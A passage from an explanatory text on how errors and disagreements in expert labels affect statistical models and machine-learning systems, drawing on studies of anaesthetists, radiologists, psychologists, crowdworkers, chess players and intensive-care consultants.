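There is reason to be wary of this near-certainty. The model assigned only one patient to category 4, so its estimates of how the anaesthetists rate such patients depend largely on its prior, the assumptions that the user supplies before seeing any data. Pullin and colleagues' default prior is equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings per true category for each expert, about 60 per cent of them correct.

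The other reason is that the model treats the repeated ratings as three separate pieces of evidence. If that anaesthetist had a stable quirk, such as an unusual worry about one kind of heart trouble, it would probably appear in all three ratings, and the model would count it three times.

Pullin and colleagues use a prior partly because the original method often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Such probabilities are implausible for any person, and they give one rater too much influence. If the estimated probability that an anaesthetist rates a category 2 patient as a 4 is 0, a single 4 from that anaesthetist rules out category 2, however many colleagues chose it.

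### What the model has to assume

Multiplying the experts' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the truth. If a case is positive, learning that A missed it must not make it more likely that B missed it too. Labels from real experts often violate this assumption. Walter and Irwig point out that errors cluster on borderline patients, who are harder to diagnose, and that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways.

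Each expert's error rates must also be stable. An expert who grows stricter over a long project, or who labels adults' cases more accurately than children's, doesn't have a single confusion matrix. Walter and Irwig describe a model in which a test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, misses a smaller share of cases where the disease is common, because infections there are heavier. The same could happen with experts, so error rates estimated on severely ill patients may be too low for a screening clinic.

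The experts must also be better than chance, because the model fits the labels equally well if we swap yes and no in the hidden truth and reverse every expert's matrix to match. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the version in which the experts are mostly right. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, recommends a prior that favours better-than-chance annotators.

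The last two assumptions are often reasonable for qualified people working on a short project. The independence assumption is most likely to fail, and its failure does the most damage.

### When most of the panel shares an error

Suppose that A and B trained under the same supervisor and now always give the same answer. A, B and C are each exactly as accurate as before, and the only change is that A and B make their mistakes on the same cases. The table shows what the Dawid–Skene model, without any prior, would estimate from a very large set of labels from all three.

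| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Specificity of A and B | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity of C | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Specificity of C | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The model treats A and B's shared opinion as the truth and estimates that neither makes errors. It also estimates that C, who is right 95 per cent of the time, misses more than half of the positives. When A and B say yes and C says no, the model now assigns a probability of about 1 to yes. The true probability is about 0.04, because B's yes adds no information to A's.

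A and B also say yes too often, since their false alarms outnumber their misses. The model therefore estimates the prevalence at 30 per cent when the true figure is 20. A developer who used these estimates to weight the experts would give the most accurate expert the least influence, which is worse than not weighting them at all.

Real errors rarely overlap this completely, but partial overlap pushes the estimates in the same direction. Walter and Irwig warn that positively correlated errors make experts' error rates look too low, and that an expert may look unskilled only because the others share mistakes. They say that readers 1 and 3 in their own X-ray data may have made the same errors, making reader 2 look worse, but that reader 2 may instead have been less accurate or used different criteria.

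Adding more experts gives some protection. With four experts, the labels supply 15 independent numbers and the model has nine unknowns, so an analyst can test whether the model fits. A poor fit suggests that some assumption is wrong but doesn't show which one, and the test may lack the power to detect a real problem. The model can also fit well when its assumptions are wrong. If a third expert always gave the same answer as A and B, the model would fit the labels perfectly and estimate that all three made no errors.

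Pullin and colleagues also analysed a set of dental X-rays that shows how hard this can be to resolve. Five dentists judged whether teeth were healthy or decayed. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy. Only the fifth dentist saw decay in another 789 teeth, while only the fourth saw it in 43 and only the third in 23.

According to the model, the first four dentists are very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better at recognising decay than health. The labels alone can't show whether the fifth dentist raises too many false alarms or the other four have all learned to ignore faint early decay that the fifth reports. The first explanation is the more natural one and may well be right. Pullin and colleagues note that X-rays alone were thought more error-prone than looking at and probing the tooth, so examining some of the 789 teeth directly would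 be a better check.

### Evidence from outside the panel

Outside evidence is useful for finding bias when its errors have different causes from the experts' errors. A second panel from the same hospital adds labels but probably shares the first panel's habits. A laboratory test, a later outcome or a set of planted cases with known answers can reveal an error that every expert makes.

**Laboratory tests and other measurements.** Walter and Irwig mention studies that compare one diagnostic method with a more definitive one, such as a biopsy for breast cancer or arteriography (an X-ray of the arteries) for coronary artery disease. This is the simplest check, but an analyst who treats an imperfect test as perfect will blame its mistakes on the experts. Suppose 20 per cent of patients are ill and the reference test is wrong about 5 per cent of the ill and 5 per cent of the healthy. An expert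 who is always right would appear to have a sensitivity of only 83 per cent, because the patients the expert seems to have missed are healthy people with false positive tests.

Doctors also tend to order definitive tests for patients they already suspect of being ill. A comparison based only on those patients shows false alarms but hardly any misses, so a bias towards "no" can go unnoticed for years. Epidemiologists deal with this by giving the definitive test to a random subsample. A developer could similarly send a random selection of the cases the panel labelled negative for testing, where that is safe and ethical.

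A developer can look for bias by comparing the experts' labels with later outcomes. If patients whom the whole panel called healthy keep coming back ill, the panel has a shared bias. This method is slow, and treatment can distort the outcomes. Outcomes are also easier to get in some professions than others. A developer can check a programmer's judgment that a piece of code works by running it, at least for the inputs someone thinks to try. A lawyer's judgment of a contract clause may never be tested, because most contracts never reach a court.

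The developer can plant cases with known answers in the experts' ordinary work, without telling them which cases these are. If the answers come from biopsies, for example, an average error in one direction across the panel is direct evidence of shared bias. If the answers come from a senior expert's opinion, the check only measures agreement with that expert.

A small set of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy. If an expert detects 80 per cent of 50 planted positives, the margin of error on that rate is about 11 percentage points either way. Known cases are also often clear-cut, which is why their answers are known, so experts will look better on them than on typical cases.

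Planted cases can also correct the Dawid–Skene model, because the algorithm can hold their true classes fixed while it estimates the rest. Suppose A, B and C had labelled 100 planted cases, 20 of them positive. A and B would be wrong together on about 6 of the positives and 16 of the negatives, so the model could no longer estimate their error rates as zero. The analyst could also see from these joint errors that A and B should not be treated as independent.

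### Training a model on patients' pain

A model can be trained to predict an outcome instead of the experts' judgement. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They wanted to know why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress, or the radiologists' grading system might miss damage inside it.

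Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. If the scale leaves out a kind of damage, radiologists who apply it correctly will agree with one another and all miss that damage.

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 patients to predict the pain each patient reported in that knee, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100. They tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients. During training, the network also had to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. But the researchers chose among versions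 of the network by how well each predicted pain.

In the test set, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of this gap disappeared when they compared patients with equally severe knee damage, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Gap in pain | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
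|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network also predicted pain better overall, accounting for 16 per cent of the variance in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the radiologists' grade. When the researchers used both to predict pain, adding the grade did not detectably improve on the network alone. The choice of measure could affect treatment. Under a simulated rule that required both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees qualified for possible surgery with the radiologists' grade and 22 per cent with the network's measure.

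Reported pain is also an imperfect target. It depends on mood, sleep, activity and medication as well as the state of the joint, and people use pain scales differently. Black patients in this study had about twice the odds of taking opioids, which could lower their reported pain and hide damage in the group the researchers were worried about. Both measures leave most of the variation in pain unexplained, so the network's score would be a poor substitute for asking a patient how much the knee hurts.

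More seriously, the network may have used information in the image that has nothing to do with the knee's condition. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn of a potential shortcut in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays, and stress that researchers need to prepare and analyse the images carefully. For example, if patients at some centres report more pain and each centre's images look slightly different, a network could improve its predictions by recognising the centre.

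Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Medical Independent (2025), the models scored an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen abstainer above a randomly chosen non-abstainer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Knee X-rays presumably don't show what people eat, so the models must have picked up something else that correlates with diet.

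Pierson and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found no sign that the network relied on image artefacts or on features specific to one recruitment site. It also still predicted pain within racial groups, so its predictions did not rest on race alone. This doesn't quite settle how much of the gap the network explained, because a network that had learned both knee damage and some visible proxy for race would pass the same test, and the proxy would inflate the 43 per cent.

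In a second experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained roughly 20 per cent of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. Pierson and colleagues conclude that diverse data helped the network learn the relevant damage, which is plausible, but a racial proxy could account for some of the difference. The 20 per cent figure is less vulnerable to that objection. The study therefore provides good evidence that the standard grades miss something in the image, but weaker evidence about how much. It does not show what they miss, because the researchers could not identify the features that the network used.

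### Separating skill from threshold

Outcomes can also show why experts differ. A radiologist who reports more pneumonia than a colleague may have a lower threshold for calling an X-ray positive, or may be worse at telling pneumonia from other shadows. The EEG studies separated these two explanations by comparing each specialist with the group's consensus, but any bias the specialists shared would also be in the consensus. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separated them for radiologists at US veterans' hospitals using what later happened to the patients.

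Their method relies on patients being assigned to radiologists almost at random within a hospital and a period of time. Every radiologist should therefore see about the same share of patients with pneumonia. For each radiologist, the researchers measured the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the share whom the radiologist had not diagnosed but who received a pneumonia diagnosis soon afterwards, which suggests a miss.

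Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 such patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Missed | Correct diagnoses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Y | 100 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Z | 100 | 15 | 35 | 65 |

Y diagnoses more patients than X, misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms. A lower threshold for diagnosis would produce this trade-off, so X and Y may be equally skilled. Z diagnoses as many patients as Y but misses three times as many cases, and does worse than X on both kinds of error. A different threshold can't explain that, so Z must be less skilled.

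The comparison doesn't require knowing that exactly 50 patients were ill. If X and Z saw the same number of ill patients and Z missed five more, Z made five fewer correct diagnoses. Z also made 30 more diagnoses in total, so Z had 35 more false alarms.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis, those who diagnosed more would have missed less, so their skill must have differed. Less skilled radiologists also seemed to set lower thresholds, which makes sense if they know they are prone to error and think a missed pneumonia is worse than an unnecessary prescription.

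The later diagnoses are an imperfect record of who had pneumonia at the time of the X-ray, because some patients catch it afterwards and others recover without returning or go to another hospital. As long as this happens equally often to every radiologist's patients, the comparison between radiologists mostly holds, but the overall miss rate becomes a less reliable guide to shared bias.

If two experts differ only in threshold, a developer can bring their labels into line by adjusting their cut-offs. If they differ in skill, forcing them to say yes equally often leaves the less skilled expert's mistakes in place and may add to them. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu had to look for cases that were assigned at random, but a labelling project can easily arrange this because software distributes its cases. Outcomes are harder to get, and few labelling contracts are likely to last long enough for anyone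 to collect them.

### Models that recognise the annotator

Testing a trained model can also reveal a problem with its labels. If the model has learned one annotator's habits along with the task, it should do worse on work from annotators who weren't represented in its training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this on three language-understanding datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*. The annotators were crowdworkers rather than experts, and they wrote the sentences and questions as well as supplying the answers.

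Geva and colleagues first gave BERT, a language model, the identity of the annotator who wrote each example, along with the example itself. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6 to 55.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

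They then trained the model to predict the annotator from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, it identified the five most productive annotators with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The score was 0.8 for the person who had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. On MNLI, which had 380 annotators and far more examples, no score reached 0.5.

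For the last test, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by certain annotators, trained on the rest, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five groups of five less productive annotators in each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group, by between 12 and 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half the groups. The 23-point figure is rough because that group had written less than 1 per cent of the dataset, or about 44 questions, so the drop across all five groups is more convincing than the size of the largest one.

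A fall in accuracy might only mean that the new annotators wrote harder questions. To check, the researchers moved 10 to 30 per cent of the held-out examples from each of the five most productive annotators, one annotator at a time, into the training set. If the questions were just harder, adding a few examples should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the annotator's style. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

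The measurements from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. BERT is tiny by current standards, and there is no reason to expect a 2026 model to lose 23 points in the same way. Geva and colleagues' advice to use different annotators for the test set and the training set doesn't depend on the model.

Later work has tried to build annotators' habits into the model instead of only testing for them. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of crowdworkers who labelled comments from Wikipedia discussions. Of the comments that both groups labelled, native English speakers marked 16.9 per cent as toxic and non-native speakers marked 11.8 per cent. Annotators over 30 also marked more comments as toxic than younger ones.

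Liu and colleagues extended the EM approach so that each annotator's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the groups they belong to. Their method estimates these group tendencies, the true labels and a text classifier at the same time. It is especially useful for annotators who have labelled only a few items, because their group's tendencies serve as a starting estimate of their own. Doctors might be grouped by where they trained, if the developer recorded it.

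However, the method has the same weakness as the Dawid–Skene model. It starts from the majority vote, and Liu and colleagues also treated that vote as the truth when they first tested whether groups differed. The group that supplies most of the annotators will therefore tend to look more accurate. Native speakers may mark more comments as toxic because they are quicker to take offence or because they notice insults that others miss, and the majority vote can't show which explanation is correct.

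How far the recognition results apply to experts depends on what the experts produce. A lawyer who writes a model answer leaves a style that a system can learn, as the crowdworkers did. A radiologist who ticks "malignant" leaves no prose, but the model might still identify the source of the label from the scan, since algorithms often rely on differences in X-ray equipment, according to Medical Independent. If each hospital's radiologists label their own patients, the model could then learn to apply a stricter standard to one hospital's images than to another's. We lack good evidence on how often this happens with professional annotators.

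A developer can adapt Geva and colleagues' test by holding out one expert's labels at a time. The test works best when the software has assigned cases at random, so that no expert has an unusually hard set. A drop in accuracy on the held-out labels shows that labels depend on who supplied them, but not which expert is right. If accuracy does not drop, that is evidence only against bias from individual habits. An expert from the same training programme may share the panel's bias, and a model that has learned that bias will score well on that expert's labels. Holding out a whole hospital or law firm is a harder test, and holding out cases with known outcomes is harder still.

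## What does a model learn from labels that contain errors?

A model trained on one expert's labels can be more accurate than the expert. A trained model gives the same answer to the same case every time, so training can remove some of the expert's occasion noise. Training doesn't remove consistent mistakes, because the model learns the rule behind them. With yes-or-no labels, even purely random errors distort what the model learns, and more data doesn't correct the distortion.

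### Models of 29 psychologists

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with simple models of their own judgement. The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven US hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire.

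For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in the fitting. He then calculated the validity of the ratings and of the models as their correlation with the diagnoses.

| Source of the prediction | Validity |
|---|---|
| Simple formula based on diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
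| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Of the 29 models, 86 per cent did better than the psychologist they imitated. Goldberg had tested the models on the same profiles he used to fit them, which could have inflated this figure. When he built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the models still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

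The advantage was small, though, and it didn't appear in every group of patients. In one of the seven groups, the typical psychologist had a validity of 0.20 and the typical model only 0.13. The diagnoses were also expert labels, so validity here means agreement with other clinicians, who may have made mistakes.

### What the model drops and what it keeps

Goldberg explained the result with an equation that splits a judge's validity into parts:

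judge's validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Rs measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the judge's ratings, and Re measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the scores in roughly the right way. C captures any accuracy that weighted sums miss, such as accuracy gained by correctly using one score only when another is high.

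The model's validity is G × Re. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08, so the model's validity was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's imperfect Rs reduces that to 0.24, and the second half of the equation adds almost 0.05, which gives the observed 0.28 after rounding. Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gains about 0.07 in validity and loses nearly 0.05.

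The model copies the psychologist's weights, so a psychologist who gives too much weight to one score passes that mistake on to the model, which then makes it on every patient. A weighted sum using the best weights for these patients would have reached a correlation of 0.46 with the actual diagnoses. The model closed only about a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist's correlation and 0.46, and most of the remaining gap was due to the psychologists' weights.

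Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model of judges with common misconceptions will also use a poor strategy.

Rs falls when a psychologist is erratic, but also when they consistently follow a rule that a weighted sum can't express, so it doesn't measure consistency alone. A linear model leaves out both the erratic variation and the rule. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could learn more of the expert's complicated rules, whether right or wrong.

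The equation also explains why modelling the average of all 29 psychologists didn't help. Averaging had already removed much of their inconsistency and raised Rs to 0.89, so the model could add little accuracy. It also lost the part of the psychologists' accuracy that wasn't linear.

### Does the model capture expertise?

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether Goldberg's models had extracted the psychologists' expertise and discarded the noise. He compared models of judges with models whose weights were random. He and a colleague fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a score known to indicate psychosis always counted towards that diagnosis, and drew the sizes at random 10,000 times.

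On Goldberg's data, the random models had an average validity of 0.30, against 0.31 for the models of the psychologists. Giving every score the same weight did better than both, at 0.34. In three of the four other datasets that Dawes reports, random weights did better than the models of the judges. Most of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from adding up the right variables consistently. The experts contributed the choice of variables and the sign of each weight, but the exact sizes of their weights added little.

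Even if a model outperforms the experts who labelled its training data, their labels may not have contained subtle knowledge, since a much cruder source of labels might have produced an equally good model.

Dawes also describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression fitted to survival data could predict it from the features they had recorded. A developer who had stored only the overall ratings would have lost the information that did predict survival.

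Later studies suggest that the gain from modelling a judge is smaller for experts than for novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, and validity rose by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero. In medicine the gain was about zero. After correcting for measurement error in a subset of the studies, they estimated an overall gain of 0.23, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method.

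Similar evidence comes from law. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* trained an algorithm to predict New York judges' bail decisions from case records. Judges also see things that the records leave out, such as a defendant's demeanour. If this extra information helped, the judges should have made better decisions than the algorithm that predicted their behaviour. The algorithm did better, which suggests that the judges were treating noise as signal.

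A second algorithm learned from defendants' behaviour instead of the judges' decisions. In a simulation, it released the same share of defendants as the judges but reduced failures to appear in court by 24.7 per cent. The researchers had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Under their most pessimistic assumption, 58 per cent of the improvement remained. As in Goldberg's study, learning from outcomes could correct mistakes that a model of the judges would have copied.

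### Random errors don't simply average out

With enough data, random labelling errors in numerical scores roughly cancel out if an expert is as likely to score a case too high as too low. Errors in yes-or-no labels don't, because a mistake on a true "yes" can only turn it into a "no".

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical test results and 300 of them are ill. An expert who misses 40 per cent of ill patients labels 180 of the 300 as ill. The expert also wrongly labels 5 per cent of the 700 healthy patients as ill, which adds 35 and brings the total to 215. A model that fits these labels perfectly will estimate that a patient with these results has a 21.5 per cent chance of being ill, although the true figure is 30 per cent. Training on a million such patients, labelled with the same error rates, would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30 per cent.

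In general, if *p* is the true probability of a yes, *a* the rate of false yeses and *b* the rate of false noes, the model learns

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.215. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive an equivalent result and stress that a larger sample doesn't reduce this bias. The learned probabilities are all right only if the false yeses and false noes happen to be equal in number for every kind of case.

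Experts who mislabel ill and healthy patients at the same rate can still make many more errors of one kind than the other. Suppose they mislabel 10 per cent of each group, and the disease affects 2 per cent of people. Because most people are healthy, the experts label far more healthy people as ill than ill people as healthy, and the model learns a disease probability of 11.6 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Gruber and colleagues show that when the error rates are equal, the bias disappears only if exactly half the cases are positive.

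Using several experts per case doesn't necessarily fix this. If three experts with the error rates in the first example made independent mistakes, a majority vote would move the learned probability further from the truth, from 21.5 to about 20 per cent, because it would remove most of the false alarms but only a few of the misses.

### When the decision survives

A wrong probability may still lead to the right decision. The formula can be rewritten as

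learned probability = a + p(1 − a − b)

If the error rates are the same for every case and add up to less than 1, the learned probability always rises with the true one. The model then ranks patients in the right order, so a hospital that can treat only the 50 sickest would choose the same 50 people as it would with error-free labels.

Decisions that depend on a cut-off are more vulnerable to label errors. With the error rates from the first example, the learned probability exceeds 0.5 only when the true probability exceeds about 0.82. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore produce a "no" for every patient whose true probability is between 0.50 and about 0.82. A developer could fix this by lowering the cut-off to 0.325, but would first have to estimate the error rates, for example with planted cases.

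If the two error rates are equal and below one-half, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same decisions as perfect labels would, but other cut-offs don't. Suppose doctors order a follow-up test for anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of disease. If both error rates are 10 per cent, the learned probability never falls below 10 per cent, so doctors would order the test for everyone.

Even the ranking of patients can be wrong when error rates differ between groups. Suppose experts miss 40 per cent of ill younger patients but only 5 per cent of ill older ones, and raise false alarms for 5 per cent of healthy people in both groups. The model then gives a younger patient with a true probability of 0.40 a score of 0.27, and ranks them below an older patient with a true probability of 0.30, who gets 0.32. Real error rates often vary in this way because errors cluster in difficult cases.

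Random errors also slow learning. In the first example, they shrink the differences between patients' learned probabilities to 55 per cent of their true size, so a model would need roughly three times as many cases to detect them. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noisy labels lowered accuracy, increased the number of training cases needed and produced more complex models.

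### Choosing the most common answer

A system that writes text or chooses moves can also improve on its teachers by discarding their less common answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models saw only the written moves and the result, not the board or the rules.

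How well the models played depended on their temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a move other than its most likely one. At a temperature of 1, a model reproduces the mixture of good and bad moves in its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, such a model can't outperform the best of the players it learned from. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always plays its most likely move. This works like a majority vote among the players, so a weak player's blunders disappear if most other players would have avoided them.

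At a temperature of 0.001, two models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1,300, both reached a rating of about 1,500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data.

The method works only if the experts make different mistakes, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states as uncorrelated errors. If 60 per cent of experts give the same wrong answer to a question, a model that reproduces their mixture is wrong 60 per cent of the time. At a temperature near 0, it gives the wrong answer every time.

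Inconsistent labelling can help a model avoid a bias that the experts share, if someone records outcomes. An employer learns how well an applicant performs only after hiring them. If recruiters always reject a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no evidence that this is a mistake. Inconsistent recruiters let a few through, so the data can show how those applicants perform. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) makes this argument about résumé screening and concludes that algorithms can remove human bias only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, they codify the bias or make it worse.

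### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues tested how far experts' differences carry over into models. The 11 Glasgow consultants had graded 60 intensive-care records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), and the researchers used each consultant's grades to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 hourly records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

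The models often classified the Swiss patients differently. The average Cohen's kappa between two models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models had also learned to rely on different variables. In deciding who was stable enough for an A, consultant 4's model relied most on the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and consultant 2's relied most on the oxygen supplied.

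The researchers compared the grades with patients' outcomes by counting an A as a prediction of discharge, an E as a prediction of death, and a B, C or D as wrong whatever the outcome. They also measured each consultant's "learnability", which is how well a model trained on some of a consultant's grades predicted the rest. The table uses the results Sylolypavan and colleagues published for each model.

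| Consultant | Learnability | Discharges recognised (of 1,300) | Deaths recognised (of 1,300) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.77 | 970 | 7 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1,064 | 239 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1,070 | 34 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 156 | 320 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 967 | 19 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 375 | 9 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 308 | 207 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 337 | 229 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.55 | 900 | 0 | 35% |
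| 9 | 0.52 | 556 | 354 | 35% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 329 | 213 | 21% |

The choice of consultant could matter a great deal to a hospital. Consultant 4's model gave an A to almost seven times as many of the discharged patients as consultant 10's did.

None of the models predicted outcomes well. Grading every patient A would have been right half the time, and only consultant 2's model matched that. But the consultants had been grading how ill a patient looked in a single hour, not predicting discharge or death, and a doctor may reasonably give a B to someone who goes home that day.

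The models' predictions agreed less for patients who were discharged (average kappa 0.21) than for those who died (0.28). The researchers suggest that clinicians themselves agree more when predicting death. The evidence for this is weak because the consultants rarely used grade E. Consultant 8 gave it to one of 60 records and consultant 4 to three, so their models learned about dying patients from only a few examples.

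### How much of the disagreement comes from the labels?

Two models can disagree even if they learn from identical labels. Random forests use random numbers in training, and with only 60 records a small change can alter many predictions. The researchers could have measured this effect by training several forests on the same consultant's grades and checking how well they agreed. If their average kappa were 0.9, the 0.255 between the consultants' models would mostly reflect the consultants' judgement, but if it were 0.4, much of the disagreement would come from the training method.

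The paper's main text reports no such comparison, but the researchers got similar results from three other kinds of model, which makes it less likely that the forests' random numbers caused the disagreement. No consultant regraded the same 60 records, so the results don't show how much each model would change if one had. The 0.255 therefore combines lasting differences between consultants with their occasional slips and the instability of models trained on very little data.

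### Choosing the most learnable consultants

Sylolypavan and colleagues also examined two common ways of settling disagreements: trusting the most senior expert and taking a vote.

They couldn't test seniority directly because the consultants were anonymous. Instead, they reasoned that if there were a "super expert", the models with the highest learnability should also do best on the Swiss patients. They considered the correlation of 0.51 between the two too weak to support the idea. But with only 11 models, that result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Learnability is also a poor stand-in for seniority, since an experienced doctor may use more complicated rules than a junior one.

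The researchers trained one model on the majority grade of all 11 consultants and another on the majority grade of the three most learnable consultants (2, 4 and 8). The first model had an F1 score of 0.254 and the second 0.438. In this test, F1 equals the share of records a model got right. The researchers concluded that developers should check learnability before combining experts' labels.

A model can learn to predict an expert's grades even when those grades are wrong. An expert who gave every patient an A would have perfect learnability, as would one who always applied the same wrong rule. Consultant 2 gave an A to 55 per cent of the records, so a model that always answered A would match more than half of that consultant's grades. A consultant who weighed several measurements together, or who used the middle grades more evenly, would be harder to predict from 60 examples.

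The scores are also imprecise. Each is based on 60 records, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Consultant 4 qualified for the selective vote with exactly 42 of 60 grades predicted correctly, while consultant 10, with 39, did not.

The selective vote's advantage also depends on how the researchers converted grades into outcomes. In a second experiment, they trained single decision trees and tested them on 1,064 Swiss patients. They first used one hour of data per patient, and then a weighted average of the grades for the last five hours. They tried both strict and lenient cut-offs for the average. The strict ones predicted discharge only for patients graded A in every hour, while the lenient ones predicted discharge for an average grade of C or better and death for D or worse. The percentages below come from the published counts of correct predictions.

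| Decision tree trained on | One hour | Five hours, strict | Five hours, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of all 11 consultants | 19% | 18% | 44% |
| Vote of the three most learnable | 39% | 35% | 45% |
| Consultant 8 (most learnable) | 31% | 28% | 42% |
| Consultant 11 (least learnable) | 17% | 15% | 52% |

With the lenient cut-offs, the selective vote got only seven more patients right than the full vote and did worse than eight of the 11 individual consultants' trees. The least learnable consultant's tree performed best, and the most learnable consultant's tree performed worst. Sylolypavan and colleagues report a correlation between learnability and performance of 0.64 under the strict cut-offs and −0.51 under the lenient ones.

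This is probably because the strict conversion favours consultants who give many As. In the one-hour test, the full and selective votes correctly identified about the same number of deaths (131 and 127), but the selective vote correctly identified 287 discharges and the full vote only 71. A consultant who reserved A for the very healthiest patients would score badly under the strict conversion even if they ranked every patient correctly. The lenient cut-offs partly correct for such differences in strictness. They also raised the average kappa between models, from 0.24 to 0.28 for discharged patients and from 0.33 to 0.59 for those who died.

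The vote may have contributed little. On the one-hour records, the tree trained on the selective vote correctly classified exactly as many discharges and deaths as the tree trained on consultant 2's grades alone.

The study is good evidence that models trained on different consultants' grades can behave very differently, but weak evidence for selecting experts by learnability, because changing the cut-offs almost eliminates the benefit. The researchers call for a larger study with many more clinicians, more balanced grades and test data from several countries.

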